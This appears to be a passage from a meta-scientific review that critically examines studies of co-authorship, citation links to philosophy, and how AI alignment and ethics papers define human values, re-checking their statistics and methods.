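The study's network of papers avoids the problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and each paper's label comes only from its own text. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, while random links would give about 52%. The other 29% of links join a safety paper and an ethics paper by the same person. This network mostly describes the habits of prolific authors, because someone with 40 papers creates 780 links while someone with two creates only one. It is still the better evidence of the two, and it suggests that the groups are clearly separate, but much less so than the headline figure implies.

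Roytburg and Miller instead think the gap between 71.2% and 83.1% arises because a few people who publish on both subjects make the literature look more integrated than the community of researchers is. They may be partly right, but the way they labelled authors would also produce a gap in that direction.

On assortativity, the scale the students used, the paper network would score about 0.40 and the author network about 0.66. Both are much higher than the students' 0.087, so subject seems to divide researchers more than type of institution does. The networks differ too much for a closer comparison.

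The choice of venues may have added to the separation. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the papers, or 21%, and researchers who publish mainly at these specialised conferences have fewer chances to meet safety researchers. Since the code and filtered data are public, someone could repeat the analysis with only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If safety and ethics authors at those conferences often write together, much of the divide would be between conferences, and it would be weaker evidence of how the two groups behave within mainstream machine learning.

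### Distances between authors

Two authors who have never written together may still share a co-author or be connected through a longer chain. Roytburg and Miller calculated the share of author pairs connected within a given number of steps, where one step goes from an author to a co-author. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the share of safety–ethics pairs one would expect to be connected if this depended only on how well connected each group is in general, and not on whether two authors worked on the same subject.

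| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each | One of each, expected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% | 18.8% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% | 34.4% |

Within three steps, a safety author and an ethics author are less likely to be connected than two authors from the same group. Within five steps, they are more likely to be connected than two ethics authors are. The main text doesn't mention this, because it compares the 16.9% only with a baseline of 21.5% from shuffled labels. Ethics authors have few links even among themselves, which lowers their chance of reaching anyone. By seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average of the two same-group rates is no longer statistically significant. The separation between the groups is therefore mostly in short co-authorship chains and fades in longer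 ones.

Even the gap at three steps may partly result from the labels. If the researchers counted only pure authors here, no safety author could be one step from an ethics author.

The baseline of 21.5% also looks too high. The table and the sizes of the two groups imply an average of about 18.6% if the labels are shuffled among only the 2,236 pure authors. The researchers probably included the mixed authors in the shuffle. Mixed authors are likely to have more papers, and so shorter paths to everyone, which would raise the baseline. Compared with 18.6%, safety–ethics pairs fall short by 1.7 percentage points rather than 4.6.

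### Authors who connect the groups

According to Roytburg and Miller, the link between the two communities depends on very few people. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The study's null models provide a baseline for this figure by showing how much the same people would matter for groups that had nothing to do with safety or ethics.

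| Share of cross-group paths | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Redrawn links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths between groups. About nine tenths of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone. The real labels add five percentage points, which is statistically significant but small. The difference from the network with redrawn links is larger, which shows that real authors form tighter clusters than they would if linked at random. Those clusters could just as well be laboratories, countries or narrower research topics.

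The study's abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to "just 5% of papers", but the only matching figure in the results is the 88.1% for the top 5% of authors.

The researchers also removed the best-connected authors to see how the network would change. When they removed 200, the share of paths running through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with redrawn links. The drop was therefore smaller than in either null model, although the researchers describe the connection between the communities as extremely fragile and write that it declined much faster than in the null models.

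This share is also the wrong measure of fragility, because it measures who is on the paths, not how many paths are left. After 100 removals, the share of the top 1% was 0.0% in the actual network and in both null models, most likely because all of the original top 1% had been removed. Paths must still have existed, since the top 5% were on 81.8% of them. In *Closing the Gap*, a blog post about the study, bradleclerc took the zero to mean that all connection between the two communities had disappeared. To measure fragility, the researchers would need to count how many safety–ethics pairs were still connected after each removal.

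Another of their results better supports the idea that well-connected authors bring the groups together. Homophily in the author network rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 authors with the most links, about 9% of the total. These authors must have had an unusually large share of the links between safety and ethics. This is partly expected, because someone with many papers has had more chances to write on both subjects.

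### Hand-picked papers or keyword searches

The false positive rates in Roytburg and Miller's test suggest that the students were right to distrust keywords. The language model corrected many of the errors in choosing papers, but whether an author counted as a safety or ethics researcher still depended on keywords. A different keyword list could have changed both the number of mixed authors and the headline result.

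A hand-picked corpus is harder to check because nobody else can apply the same rule, but it can include influential work from anywhere. The students' 200 papers include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 preprint. The keyword corpus, which contains only conference papers from 2020 onward, leaves it out.

Each method also biases the answer about alignment's place in machine learning. Insiders are likely to recommend papers by people they know, so a canon based on their recommendations will tend to look like the work of a community with its own members. A keyword search also collects papers by machine learning researchers who work on robustness or interpretability and may never have considered themselves part of that community.

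Researchers could test the two corpora against each other. They could check how many of the 200 papers the keyword search found, counting only those that appeared at the 12 venues since 2020. Practitioners could also read a random sample of the papers labelled as safety and say which they consider part of their field. If they rejected most, the keyword corpus would cover much more than the safety community's work. If they accepted papers by many authors missing from the students' network, the canon would be too narrow to show who belongs to the field.

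### Links that neither network includes

Both networks leave out most of the collaborations that would show whether alignment is part of machine learning. The students collected only safety papers, so if a safety researcher also writes about computer vision with different colleagues, their network omits those colleagues. Roytburg and Miller started with a much better source, but before drawing any links they discarded 95,887 papers that were about neither safety nor ethics. Those papers come from the same conferences as the ones they kept and, presumably, often from the same people.

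Restoring them would allow a direct test. For every author of a safety paper, an analyst could count that person's other papers at the same conferences and the co-authors who had never written about safety. If both counts were far lower than for authors in a specialty of similar size, such as machine translation, that would support the claim that safety is a separate field. To answer the question for alignment alone, the analyst would first have to separate it from the rest of safety research.

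Links to philosophers are harder to trace because neither team recorded authors' disciplines or included philosophy journals. No published study seems to have counted papers that safety researchers and philosophers wrote together. The closest study, *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025), examined the disciplines of authors on 101,919 arXiv papers from 2014 to 2024. The papers came from arXiv's sections on artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society.

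The team labelled each author by their previous publications, using three broad areas: computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. Authors with at least 90% of their publications in one area got that label, and the rest got two labels. The team then used a classifier trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to look for "societal" content in each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, meaning ethical values such as fairness, privacy and safety or topics such as healthcare and misinformation.

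Teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar, but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, wrote the most about societal matters. On average, 20.9% of their sentences were societal, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists. But these mixed teams' share of all societal sentences fell from 25.7% in 2014 to 3.8% in 2024, while the share from teams of computer scientists rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. The share from other types of team, including some with authors from all three areas, stayed at about a quarter.

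The total was growing rapidly, so the number of mixed teams could have risen even as their share fell. The fall therefore doesn't mean that fewer philosophers or social scientists were taking part. Markus and colleagues suggest that computer scientists may have taken up social questions themselves, or that researchers who combine computing with social science now count as computer scientists. The arXiv data may also miss work on AI by scholars in other disciplines, who often publish it in their own journals.

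The results are only indirect evidence about alignment, because a paper on medical scans counts as societal just as one on deceptive AI systems does, and philosophers share a category with economists and psychologists. A more specific study could take an existing list of safety papers, look up every author's earlier publications, and count the papers with at least one author trained or published in philosophy. The same count for mathematics or economics would serve as a comparison. The philosophy count would still miss philosophers who publish alone, whose influence on alignment research would show up only in citations.

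## Citations between AI research and philosophy

Citations could reveal ties to philosophy that co-authorship networks miss. Several teams have counted how often AI papers cite other disciplines, either across AI as a whole or within a branch such as language processing or explainable AI. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for alignment, so the evidence about alignment is indirect.

### AI research since 1950

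In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced AI research from 1950 onwards using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers and their citations. They found that early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art strongly, while modern AI papers cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. *evolution of AI*, a short summary on one of the researchers' websites, adds that AI has also come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

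Early AI researchers may have cited philosophy partly because there was little computer science to cite. Philosophy's share of AI's references could also fall because reference lists got longer, even if researchers stayed just as interested in philosophy. If a typical paper went from ten references to 50, with one to philosophy in each case, philosophy's share would fall from 10% to 2%.

Whether a field cites philosophy "strongly" also depends on the comparison. Large disciplines attract more citations because they publish more, so analysts often compare a field's citations with an expected level. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Psychology was the third most cited discipline outside computer science, with 2.6% of these citations,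 but its average share across 23 fields, including psychology itself, was about five percentage points higher. Claims about philosophy similarly need to compare its share of a field's citations both with other disciplines' shares and with its own average across fields.

Computer science received 81.8% of the citations in NLP papers. The next four disciplines were linguistics (7.6%), mathematics, psychology and sociology (1.0%), so philosophy can have received no more than about 1%. That small share doesn't mean that NLP researchers ignore philosophy, since even half a percent of the 3.1 million citations would be more than 15,000.

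Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020, which fits the trend that Frank and colleagues found. The share of NLP papers' citations that went to other NLP papers also rose, from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues regard this as growing insularity, but it only brought NLP up to the average for all 23 fields by 2022. By that standard, alignment would not be unusually isolated if a count showed that 40% of its citations went to other alignment papers.

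Frank and colleagues found that other fields, including the social sciences, had not cited AI research in proportion to its growing output. They suggested this was because AI researchers increasingly publish at specialised conferences instead of in journals, and because companies do more of the research. Frank writes in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that social scientists are less likely to cite AI research by company authors. Outsiders may be especially likely to miss alignment research, since much of it appears at conferences, on a forum or on company websites.

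Still, citing AI research in proportion to its output is a demanding standard. A philosopher who writes about language models can understand the technology without citing twice as many AI papers when the number published doubles.

### Five subfields of AI

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. It divides them into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, NLP, and web search and information retrieval. The machine learning papers come from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

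The researchers measured how interdisciplinary a paper is by sorting its references by discipline and calculating the Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each discipline's share of the references. *H* is zero if all the references are from one discipline and rises as they spread more evenly over more disciplines. With natural logarithms, a paper that cites two disciplines equally scores 0.69, and one that cites seven equally scores 1.95. Machine learning papers averaged about 1.9, and papers in the other subfields about 1.5.

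These scores don't depend on which disciplines a paper cites. A paper with half its references to computer science and half to statistics scores 0.69, and would score the same if philosophy replaced statistics. For machine learning, the researchers trace about 30% of citations to statistics and statistical physics and about 20% to engineering. Computer vision draws mainly on engineering, and NLP on linguistics, neuroscience and psychology. The researchers don't name philosophy as a main source for any of the five subfields. This gives no sign that AI has returned to philosophy since the earlier study, but a discipline with around 1% of the citations probably wouldn't stand out in this comparison.

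The disciplinary labels, which come from OpenAlex, also look unreliable. For web search, the researchers attribute more than 80% of one set of citations to computational mechanics, a branch of engineering that simulates physical structures. Research on search engines is unlikely to depend so heavily on that field, so OpenAlex has probably put many computing papers in the wrong category. It could misplace philosophical works too.

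The machine learning sample is also incomplete. It has 23,135 papers for the whole period, but the conference study that used a language model to find safety papers counted 22,661 at the same three conferences in 2019 to 2023 alone. If the sample included all of those, it would have fewer than 500 papers from the previous 19 years and the first half of 2024, when the conferences accepted many times that number. Li and colleagues found papers by DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, and many machine learning conference papers don't have one.

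Even a complete sample would provide little evidence about alignment, because safety papers made up only 1.9% of those accepted at the three conferences from 2019 to 2024. If a tenth of the references in every safety paper had been to philosophy, philosophy's share of all the conferences' references would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also write in their abstract that the subfields' reliance on outside disciplines has grown, but in their results that interdisciplinarity stayed largely the same. The claim of growth seems to rest partly on citations among the five subfields. For example, general AI papers once cited their own subfield at twice the expected rate, and later at only 0.4 times that rate. If they cited machine learning papers instead, they came to rely more on another part of AI, not on philosophy.

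### The philosophy that explainable AI cites

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It overlaps with interpretability, though much of it has little to do with alignment. For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 XAI papers published by the end of 2022, using keyword searches, existing reading lists and citations. He then used subject labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar to examine which works in other disciplines these papers cited.

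When computer scientists working on explainable AI (XAI) cited philosophy, 32% of their citations went to ten works. The ten most cited works in psychology and in computer science each received about 7% of the citations to their discipline. In law, the figure was 80%, but the published percentages imply only about 54 citations to law in total, and a small total can itself produce this kind of concentration. That explanation is less likely for philosophy, where the percentages imply more than 500 citations. These researchers seem to have used a much narrower range of philosophy than of psychology.

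The most cited work, with 6.4% of the citations, was "Contrastive Explanation" by the philosopher Peter Lipton. He analysed explanations as answers to why one thing happened rather than another. This is useful for XAI because someone refused a loan usually wants to know what would have led to approval. "Studies in the Logic of Explanation", a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, was also among the ten.

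But many of the ten works are not by philosophers. *Causality* and *The Book of Why*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, received 12.2% of the citations to philosophy, including those to a probable second record of *Causality*. A paper by psychologists received another 1.7%, and together these works account for more than two fifths of the citations to the ten works. Some of the apparent influence of philosophy therefore comes from computer scientists citing another computer scientist on a subject that philosophers also study.

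Classification errors can easily distort counts for a discipline that receives few citations. Wahle and colleagues put the accuracy of Semantic Scholar's subject classifier at 86%. If five in every 1,000 citations went to philosophy and the classifier mislabeled 1% of the others as philosophy, it would add about ten false citations to the five real ones, tripling philosophy's apparent share.

Jacovi also found that philosophical papers on XAI cited very different works of philosophy than the computer scientists did. Alignment researchers might likewise cite a few classics on rationality or ethics but miss what philosophers currently write about AI.

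### Why citation indexes miss philosophy

Philosophers receive fewer citations than researchers in most disciplines. In *Citation Rates by Academic Field*, Schwitzgebel (2022) ranked 131 subfields by the total citations of their 25th most cited researcher, using data from Scopus, a database made up mostly of journal articles. Philosophy came 126th. Its 25th most cited researcher had 3,600 citations, compared with 142,418 in developmental biology.

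Schwitzgebel suggests several reasons for the 40-to-1 gap, including that philosophers write more books, have fewer co-authors and publish less often. Having fewer co-authors matters less in a study of links between fields. When someone cites a paper with ten authors, a ranking of researchers credits all ten, but a study that counts papers records only one citation. The gap therefore exaggerates the disadvantage philosophy would have in such a study.

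The coverage of books is a more serious problem. Saul Kripke, one of the most influential philosophers of the last century, doesn't appear in the ranking, presumably because Scopus left out the books he is best known for. Nick Bostrom ranks 65th, but his rank is probably a poor measure of his influence on alignment researchers, many of whom would cite his book *Superintelligence* rather than his journal articles. Daniel Dennett is missing from the philosophers because the database classifies him under AI and image processing.

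AI researchers may also cite philosophy through books and reference works. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) cites Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* and several entries from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. A count of only citations to philosophy journals would miss all of these. Citation counts can also miss philosophy's links to AI research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), an article on a possible tradeoff between the two risks, cites the encyclopedia, arXiv preprints on alignment and an OpenAI blog post. A citation index might leave out the blog post, although it links the article directly to a company's alignment work.

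Writers can refer to a philosopher's work without formally citing it, for example by mentioning Kant's view of promises without citing an edition. *A Computational Analysis and Visualization of In-Text Reference Networks Across Philosophical Texts* (2025) notes that most citation studies use only formal citations, and that studies of informal ones usually cover a small number of works. According to Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, Meena Krishnamurthy and Jessica Wilson argue that philosophers also widely neglect to cite clearly relevant research. If so, philosophers may cite few alignment papers partly because they cite sparingly in general.

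Philosophical ideas can also reach alignment researchers indirectly. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back through "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they describe as philosophers. A researcher who takes up one of the problems in that paper may cite the paper but not Bostrom. This becomes more likely the more successful an idea is, because researchers stop citing sources for what everyone in the field already knows. Citations to Bostrom could therefore fall even if his influence stayed the same.

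Katie Plaisance, who has interviewed philosophers of science about their influence, commented on Schwitzgebel's post that many of them could point to effects on science that had left no citations. Others had found scientists citing them for views opposite to their own. Reading alignment papers is a better way to learn how researchers use philosophical concepts than counting citations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes this approach with 94 papers.

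### How to count alignment's citations

PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, lists articles on alignment from philosophy journals, such as "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" in *Philosophical Studies* and a paper on Wittgenstein and alignment in *Philosophy and Technology*. The archive also records citations, and one of its lists shows nine works on AI that cite the same source. Five appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, two in *Philosophy and Technology* and one in *AI and Ethics*, and one was an unpublished manuscript. None came from a machine learning conference. One of the nine replies to another, which suggests that philosophers writing on the subject have a debate of their own.

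This is not evidence that machine learning researchers ignore the debate, because nine works are very few and a philosophy archive is unlikely to record most citations from machine learning papers.

Petrovich and Viola (2024), in *Mapping the philosophy and neuroscience nexus through citation analysis*, examined how visible neuroscience was in philosophy and philosophy in neuroscience, how this changed over time, and where in philosophy interest in neuroscience was strongest. A better study of alignment and philosophy would follow this model and look at citations in both directions, because philosophers could cite alignment papers regularly without any alignment researcher citing them back.

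In the simplest study, two people would read the reference lists of 200 randomly chosen alignment papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, without needing a citation index, and record any philosophical works, including books and encyclopedia entries. They could draw the sample from the conference study's 621 papers on alignment training and scalable oversight. They would do the same for 200 other machine learning papers from the same years, to show how often machine learning papers in general cite philosophy. Samples of this size could distinguish a rate of 10% among alignment papers from 3% among the others, but not from 7%.

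The readers would have to decide beforehand what counts as philosophy. "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" appeared in a philosophy journal, but its authors include computer scientists. Pearl's *Causality* is also hard to classify, since philosophers discuss it but Pearl is a computer scientist. If the readers recorded both where each work was published and its authors' disciplines, other people could apply a different definition to the same data.

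To measure how often philosophers cite alignment research, the readers could take 200 articles about AI from philosophy journals and count references to alignment papers, forum posts and company reports. They would need to avoid taking most of the articles from a single special issue, because its contributors would probably have read each other's drafts and cited the same few works. Alignment Forum posts would need a separate sample, because their authors often link to sources in the text instead of listing them at the end.

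The results should also show which works the alignment papers cite. If most citations were to *Superintelligence*, that would show that alignment researchers acknowledge where some of their questions came from, but not that they follow what philosophers publish now. Citations to recent articles by many philosophers would be much stronger evidence of a continuing exchange.

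## Reading and coding what the papers say

Several teams have read collections of papers, or at least their abstracts, and sorted the contents into categories, a procedure called coding. Their results show how often papers define the values AI systems are meant to follow, where those definitions come from, and which philosophical questions come up. No team coded philosophy journals for comparison.

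### What 94 papers mean by values

Andrew Smart and colleagues coded 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* to find out what each one assumes human values to be. They started from four "seed" papers on training AI systems with human preferences or feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations. They then searched for work on "value alignment" that cites the seeds and collected 576 papers dated 2016 to 2024. They ranked these by number of citations and discarded any that used the phrase only in passing, so values are a central subject of the 94 they kept.

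The team wrote a rubric of 13 questions, drawing on philosophy, sociology and anthropology. Most offered two opposed answers and a "not applicable" option. One question was whether a paper assumes monism, the view that a single value such as happiness explains the worth of everything else, or pluralism, the view that several things are good in themselves. Another was whether its account of values is "thin", treating them as inputs to a calculation, or "thick", describing them within the life of a particular society. Two of the study's co-authors annotated each paper.

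| Question | Most common answer | Share | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | No | 79% | 75% |
| Can values be measured? | Yes | 90% | 89% |
| Are values preferences or principles? | Preferences (principles: 9%) | 82% | 86% |
| Does the paper use utility maximisation? | Yes | 87% | 84% |
| Does it say which people's values it means? | No | 91% | 80% |
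| Do values change? | No | 53% | 51% |
| Is the account thin or thick? | Thin (thick: 3%) | 66% | 53% |

The last two results deserve little weight, because the annotators disagreed about nearly half of the papers. Agreement on monism and pluralism was only slightly higher, at 54%. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 figures they publish average 70%. They may have calculated the higher figure after the team had discussed some of its disagreements.

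The finding about definitions is also less exact than it looks. Two annotators who each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers would agree 67% of the time, not far below the actual 75%. The published percentages seem to pool both annotators' answers. If so, both found a definition in roughly 9% of the papers, only one did in 25%, and neither did in the remaining two thirds. The share of papers that define values would then be 9% if both annotators had to find a definition and about a third if one was enough, which is a minority in either case.

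Pooling might also explain an inconsistency in the figures on human raters. According to the study, 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated a model's answers, but 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the other 23%, 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The numbers would fit if the 29 were annotations rather than papers, since each paper had two annotations.

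### How the seed papers shaped the result

In the method that the seed papers made popular, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model then learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. Many researchers use the Bradley–Terry formula for this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. Developers then train the AI system to produce answers with high scores.

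Preference training takes people's preferences as evidence of what they value, turns them into numbers and maximises the result. A paper that uses it will therefore count as treating values as preferences, as measurable and as something to maximise, whatever its authors think about ethics. The figures of 82%, 90% and 87% mainly show that papers citing work on preference training tend to use preference training. Smart and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the high figure for utility maximisation is not surprising given how the method works.

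The seeds had less influence on whether papers define values, because researchers can use preference data and still explain what they take values to be and how well preferences represent them. One of the seed papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, comes close to doing this. It states that the procedure matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the researchers and the people they hired to label answers, rather than to human values more broadly. Discarding the papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing should also have raised the proportion with a definition. The lack of definitions is therefore better evidence about the field than the prevalence of preferences.

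The formula also shows why it matters whose values a paper means. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A because they put honesty first, and 40% prefer answer B because they put kindness first. The formula gives A a score about 0.4 higher, the same difference it would give if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked A 60% of the time. The system being trained therefore gets the same signal from a disagreement about values as from a weak shared preference.

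The annotators brought their own views to the papers. Their team names "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment", the *Philosophical Studies* article that criticises equating values with preferences, as one of its starting points. Annotators who favoured preference training might have accepted more passages as definitions.

Different seeds would be a stronger test. Papers that cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 article on values and alignment, or "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper on systems that accept correction, would probably discuss principles more often. Still, the sample may be fairly typical of alignment research at machine learning conferences, because alignment training accounted for 457 of the 621 papers in the two subdomains closest to alignment in the study of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The sample is a much poorer guide to the theoretical work on the Alignment Forum.

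### Where definitions of values come from

For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus for computer science work on value alignment and human preferences published up to November 2023. They screened 734 results down to 128 papers and added 44 works from their bibliographies. A single coder went through the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 works, then coded 85 of them in full. The team chose the 85 partly by favouring work on building systems over work on governance or the moral status of machines.

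They too found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They suggest treating values as the most general of the three. People form goals by applying their values to a situation, and their preferences rank the available options. With a care robot, for example, the value might be privacy, the goal might be to keep a patient's diagnosis from visitors, and the patient might prefer that the robot wait outside during visits.

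This result only partly confirms the one from the 94 papers, because the Scopus search also included "human preferences" as a subject. But the most prominent technical paper in this review was a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what a person wants while acting alongside them. That paper was not one of the four seeds. The habit of treating preferences as values therefore extends beyond papers that train chatbots on pairs of answers.

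Most of the papers in the review took their idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He proposed a fixed set of basic values, such as security and self-direction, that people in all cultures share but rank differently. McKinlay and colleagues attribute the theory's popularity to its strong empirical support and a structure that is easy to implement in software. Smart and colleagues, who also found papers that use the theory, classify it as monist because a person's ranking settles every conflict between values. McKinlay and colleagues instead stress that some values oppose each other, so people have to make trade-offs. Since experts describe the same theory so differently, it is not surprising that the annotators often disagreed about monism.

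The review lists many other disciplines that alignment papers draw on, but does not count how often each appears. Authors use psychology and cognitive science to understand how people make decisions, and philosophy and law to understand what values are and how to explain a system's choices. The review summarises the subjects that papers mention most by quoting a list that includes psychology, law, history, sociology, anthropology, political science and economics, but not philosophy. Papers can also mention a discipline without using it. Anthropology is on the list, yet Smart and colleagues, who looked for anthropological ideas of value, write that alignment researchers have ignored the field.

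Philosophy is most visible in the review's discussion of ethical theories. The papers centred on three Western ones:

- Consequentialism, usually in the form of utilitarianism, judges an action by its effects.
- Deontology asks whether the person acted from good intentions, met their obligations and respected other people's rights.
- Virtue ethics asks what kind of person deserves praise and what kind of life is worth living.

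Machine learning has favoured utilitarianism because a system trained to maximise a score resembles an agent that maximises good effects. Most of the deontological papers were theoretical analyses, and working systems based on virtue ethics were at an early stage. Engineers may therefore have arrived at something like utilitarianism through their tools rather than by reading philosophers. Both reviews also trace the utilitarian approach to economics, where theorists have long modelled people as maximising utility.

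This review contains much more ethical theory than the study of 94 papers, and its search method probably explains much of the difference. After seeing their first results, McKinlay and colleagues ran an extra search on subjects including virtue ethics and the social contract. They also included papers that did not try to train a model. However, they kept only publications that Scopus classes as computer science, so they missed articles from journals classed solely as philosophy.

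Even with the extra search, the reviewers found less work on which values a system should have than on getting a system to follow given values. Much of the work on which values a system should have was general and did not lead to procedures developers could use. The reviewers quote an earlier survey's warning that philosophers working alone can produce theories too abstract to implement, and that computer scientists working alone may implement a mistaken version of a theory.

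### How language researchers justify their targets

A paper can also use values without defining them if it justifies its choice of behaviour in some other way. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined such justifications in research on language processing. They began with 37,260 abstracts published from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers. They kept 1,089 with at least two keywords from a list including "alignment", "value", "moral", "feedback" and "preferences", then used a topic-sorting program to help reduce these to 790. Annotators read the titles and abstracts and found 497 papers on alignment. The final corpus contains the 281 of these that dealt with text and with how AI systems should behave in society.

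The annotators labelled each paper's target, meaning the behaviour it tries to produce or measure. The most common label was "underspecified", used when the abstract did not make the target clear. A program also sorted the papers into ten clusters by the words in their abstracts. Two clusters on learning from preferences and feedback held 75 papers, 27% of the corpus. Three clusters on values, morality and culture held 66 in total, bias and stereotyping had 45, and safety against harmful requests had 32.

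The 27% can't be compared directly with the 82% in the study of 94 papers, because a paper on safety or personalisation may also use preference data. But the lower figure suggests that preferences would have been less dominant if Smart and colleagues had started from a broader set of papers. Even 27% may be too high for alignment research in general, since "preferences", "feedback" and "reinforcement" were three of the seven keywords.

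Dönmez and Falenska counted a choice as justified if a paper connected it to a named theory, a concept from social science or a reasoned argument about the behaviour or the people concerned. They concluded that papers rarely did this. Papers on preferences usually let the available ratings determine what counted as good behaviour. Many papers on safety took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited other populations or uses.

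They read the papers on values, morality and culture most closely, and they list which of them have a clear theoretical basis. They give no totals, but the lists name 66 papers, the same number as the three clusters contain, so they probably cover nearly all of them. Of the 66, 24 have an explicit basis in a known theory, 34 define their central concept loosely, and eight refer to a theory or tradition but tie the concept to their own method. The ratio of explicit to loose was highest for papers on morality (11 to 10) and lowest for papers on values (seven to 14). The share with an explicit basis is likely to be lower than 24 in 66 across the whole corpus, because papers about morality or values have the most obvious reason to name a theory.

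The theories in those 24 papers come largely from the social sciences. Researchers borrowed values questionnaires, moral psychology tests and surveys that compare countries. Moral foundations theory, for example, describes recurring moral concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and how strongly different groups feel them. A developer can use it to check whether a chatbot's answers appeal to some of these concerns and neglect others.

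Such theories describe what people value, but they don't determine whose values a system should follow when people disagree. That question is part of what Dale and Saad call the normative problem. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge this limit, although they recommend that researchers base their work on social science. A paper that measures a model against Schwartz's values could meet their standard for justification without addressing the main philosophical question.

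### Philosophical topics in safety and ethics papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh covered far more papers, 3,550 in all, but used only their titles and abstracts. The ethics half consists of 1,770 papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences. The safety half has 1,780, of which 383 come from the pair's earlier review, *AI safety for everyone* (2025), and 1,397 from research groups and individuals added for the new study. The earlier review covered mostly peer-reviewed work and, like the new study, found robustness to be the most prominent subject.

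The safety and ethics papers differ clearly in vocabulary. Words such as "injustice", "participatory" and "intersectional" appear almost exclusively in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic", "backdoor" and "autoencoder" in the safety papers. To see whether the fields were converging, the authors converted each abstract into an embedding and calculated the average similarity between safety and ethics papers for each year. This similarity rose over time, with safety papers becoming more like the average ethics paper. Ethics papers did not move towards the average safety paper in the same way.

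The authors caution that AI writing tools may have made all scientific prose more alike. Safety and ethics abstracts could also have become more similar because safety researchers who used to study robots and game-playing agents now write about chatbots, as ethics researchers do. Someone could test both explanations by measuring whether safety abstracts became more similar to abstracts on unrelated machine learning topics too. If they did, the rise in similarity would not be evidence of a special convergence with ethics. Even if the two groups now write about the same subjects, that would not mean they had started to work together, which co-authorship data measure more directly.

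One author coded each paper by hand, giving it up to three labels for the risks it discusses and up to three for the responses it proposes. The table shows the most common label of each kind and several labels close to philosophy.

| Safety label | Times used | Ethics label | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: poor modelling choices | 282 | Risk: bias in automated decisions | 843 |
| Response: coping with unfamiliar data | 217 | Response: understanding sources of bias | 453 |
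| Response: learning human values through rewards | 122 | Response: asking people about their preferences or values | 114 |
| Response: normative work on value alignment and corrigibility | 81 | Response: understanding conflicts between values | 71 |
| Response: decision theory | 74 | Response: metaethics and cross-cultural ethics | 55 |

The authors identify seven areas of risk that both fields study, including unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They also find at least five shared areas of response, and consider the effort to learn human values and preferences perhaps the most striking. Other subjects get more attention in one field than in the other. The label for designing systems with the people affected appears 290 times for ethics, while safety papers hardly ever took this approach. The risk label for jailbreaking, or tricking a model into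 ignoring its safeguards, appears 82 times for safety, compared with seven for its nearest equivalent in ethics.

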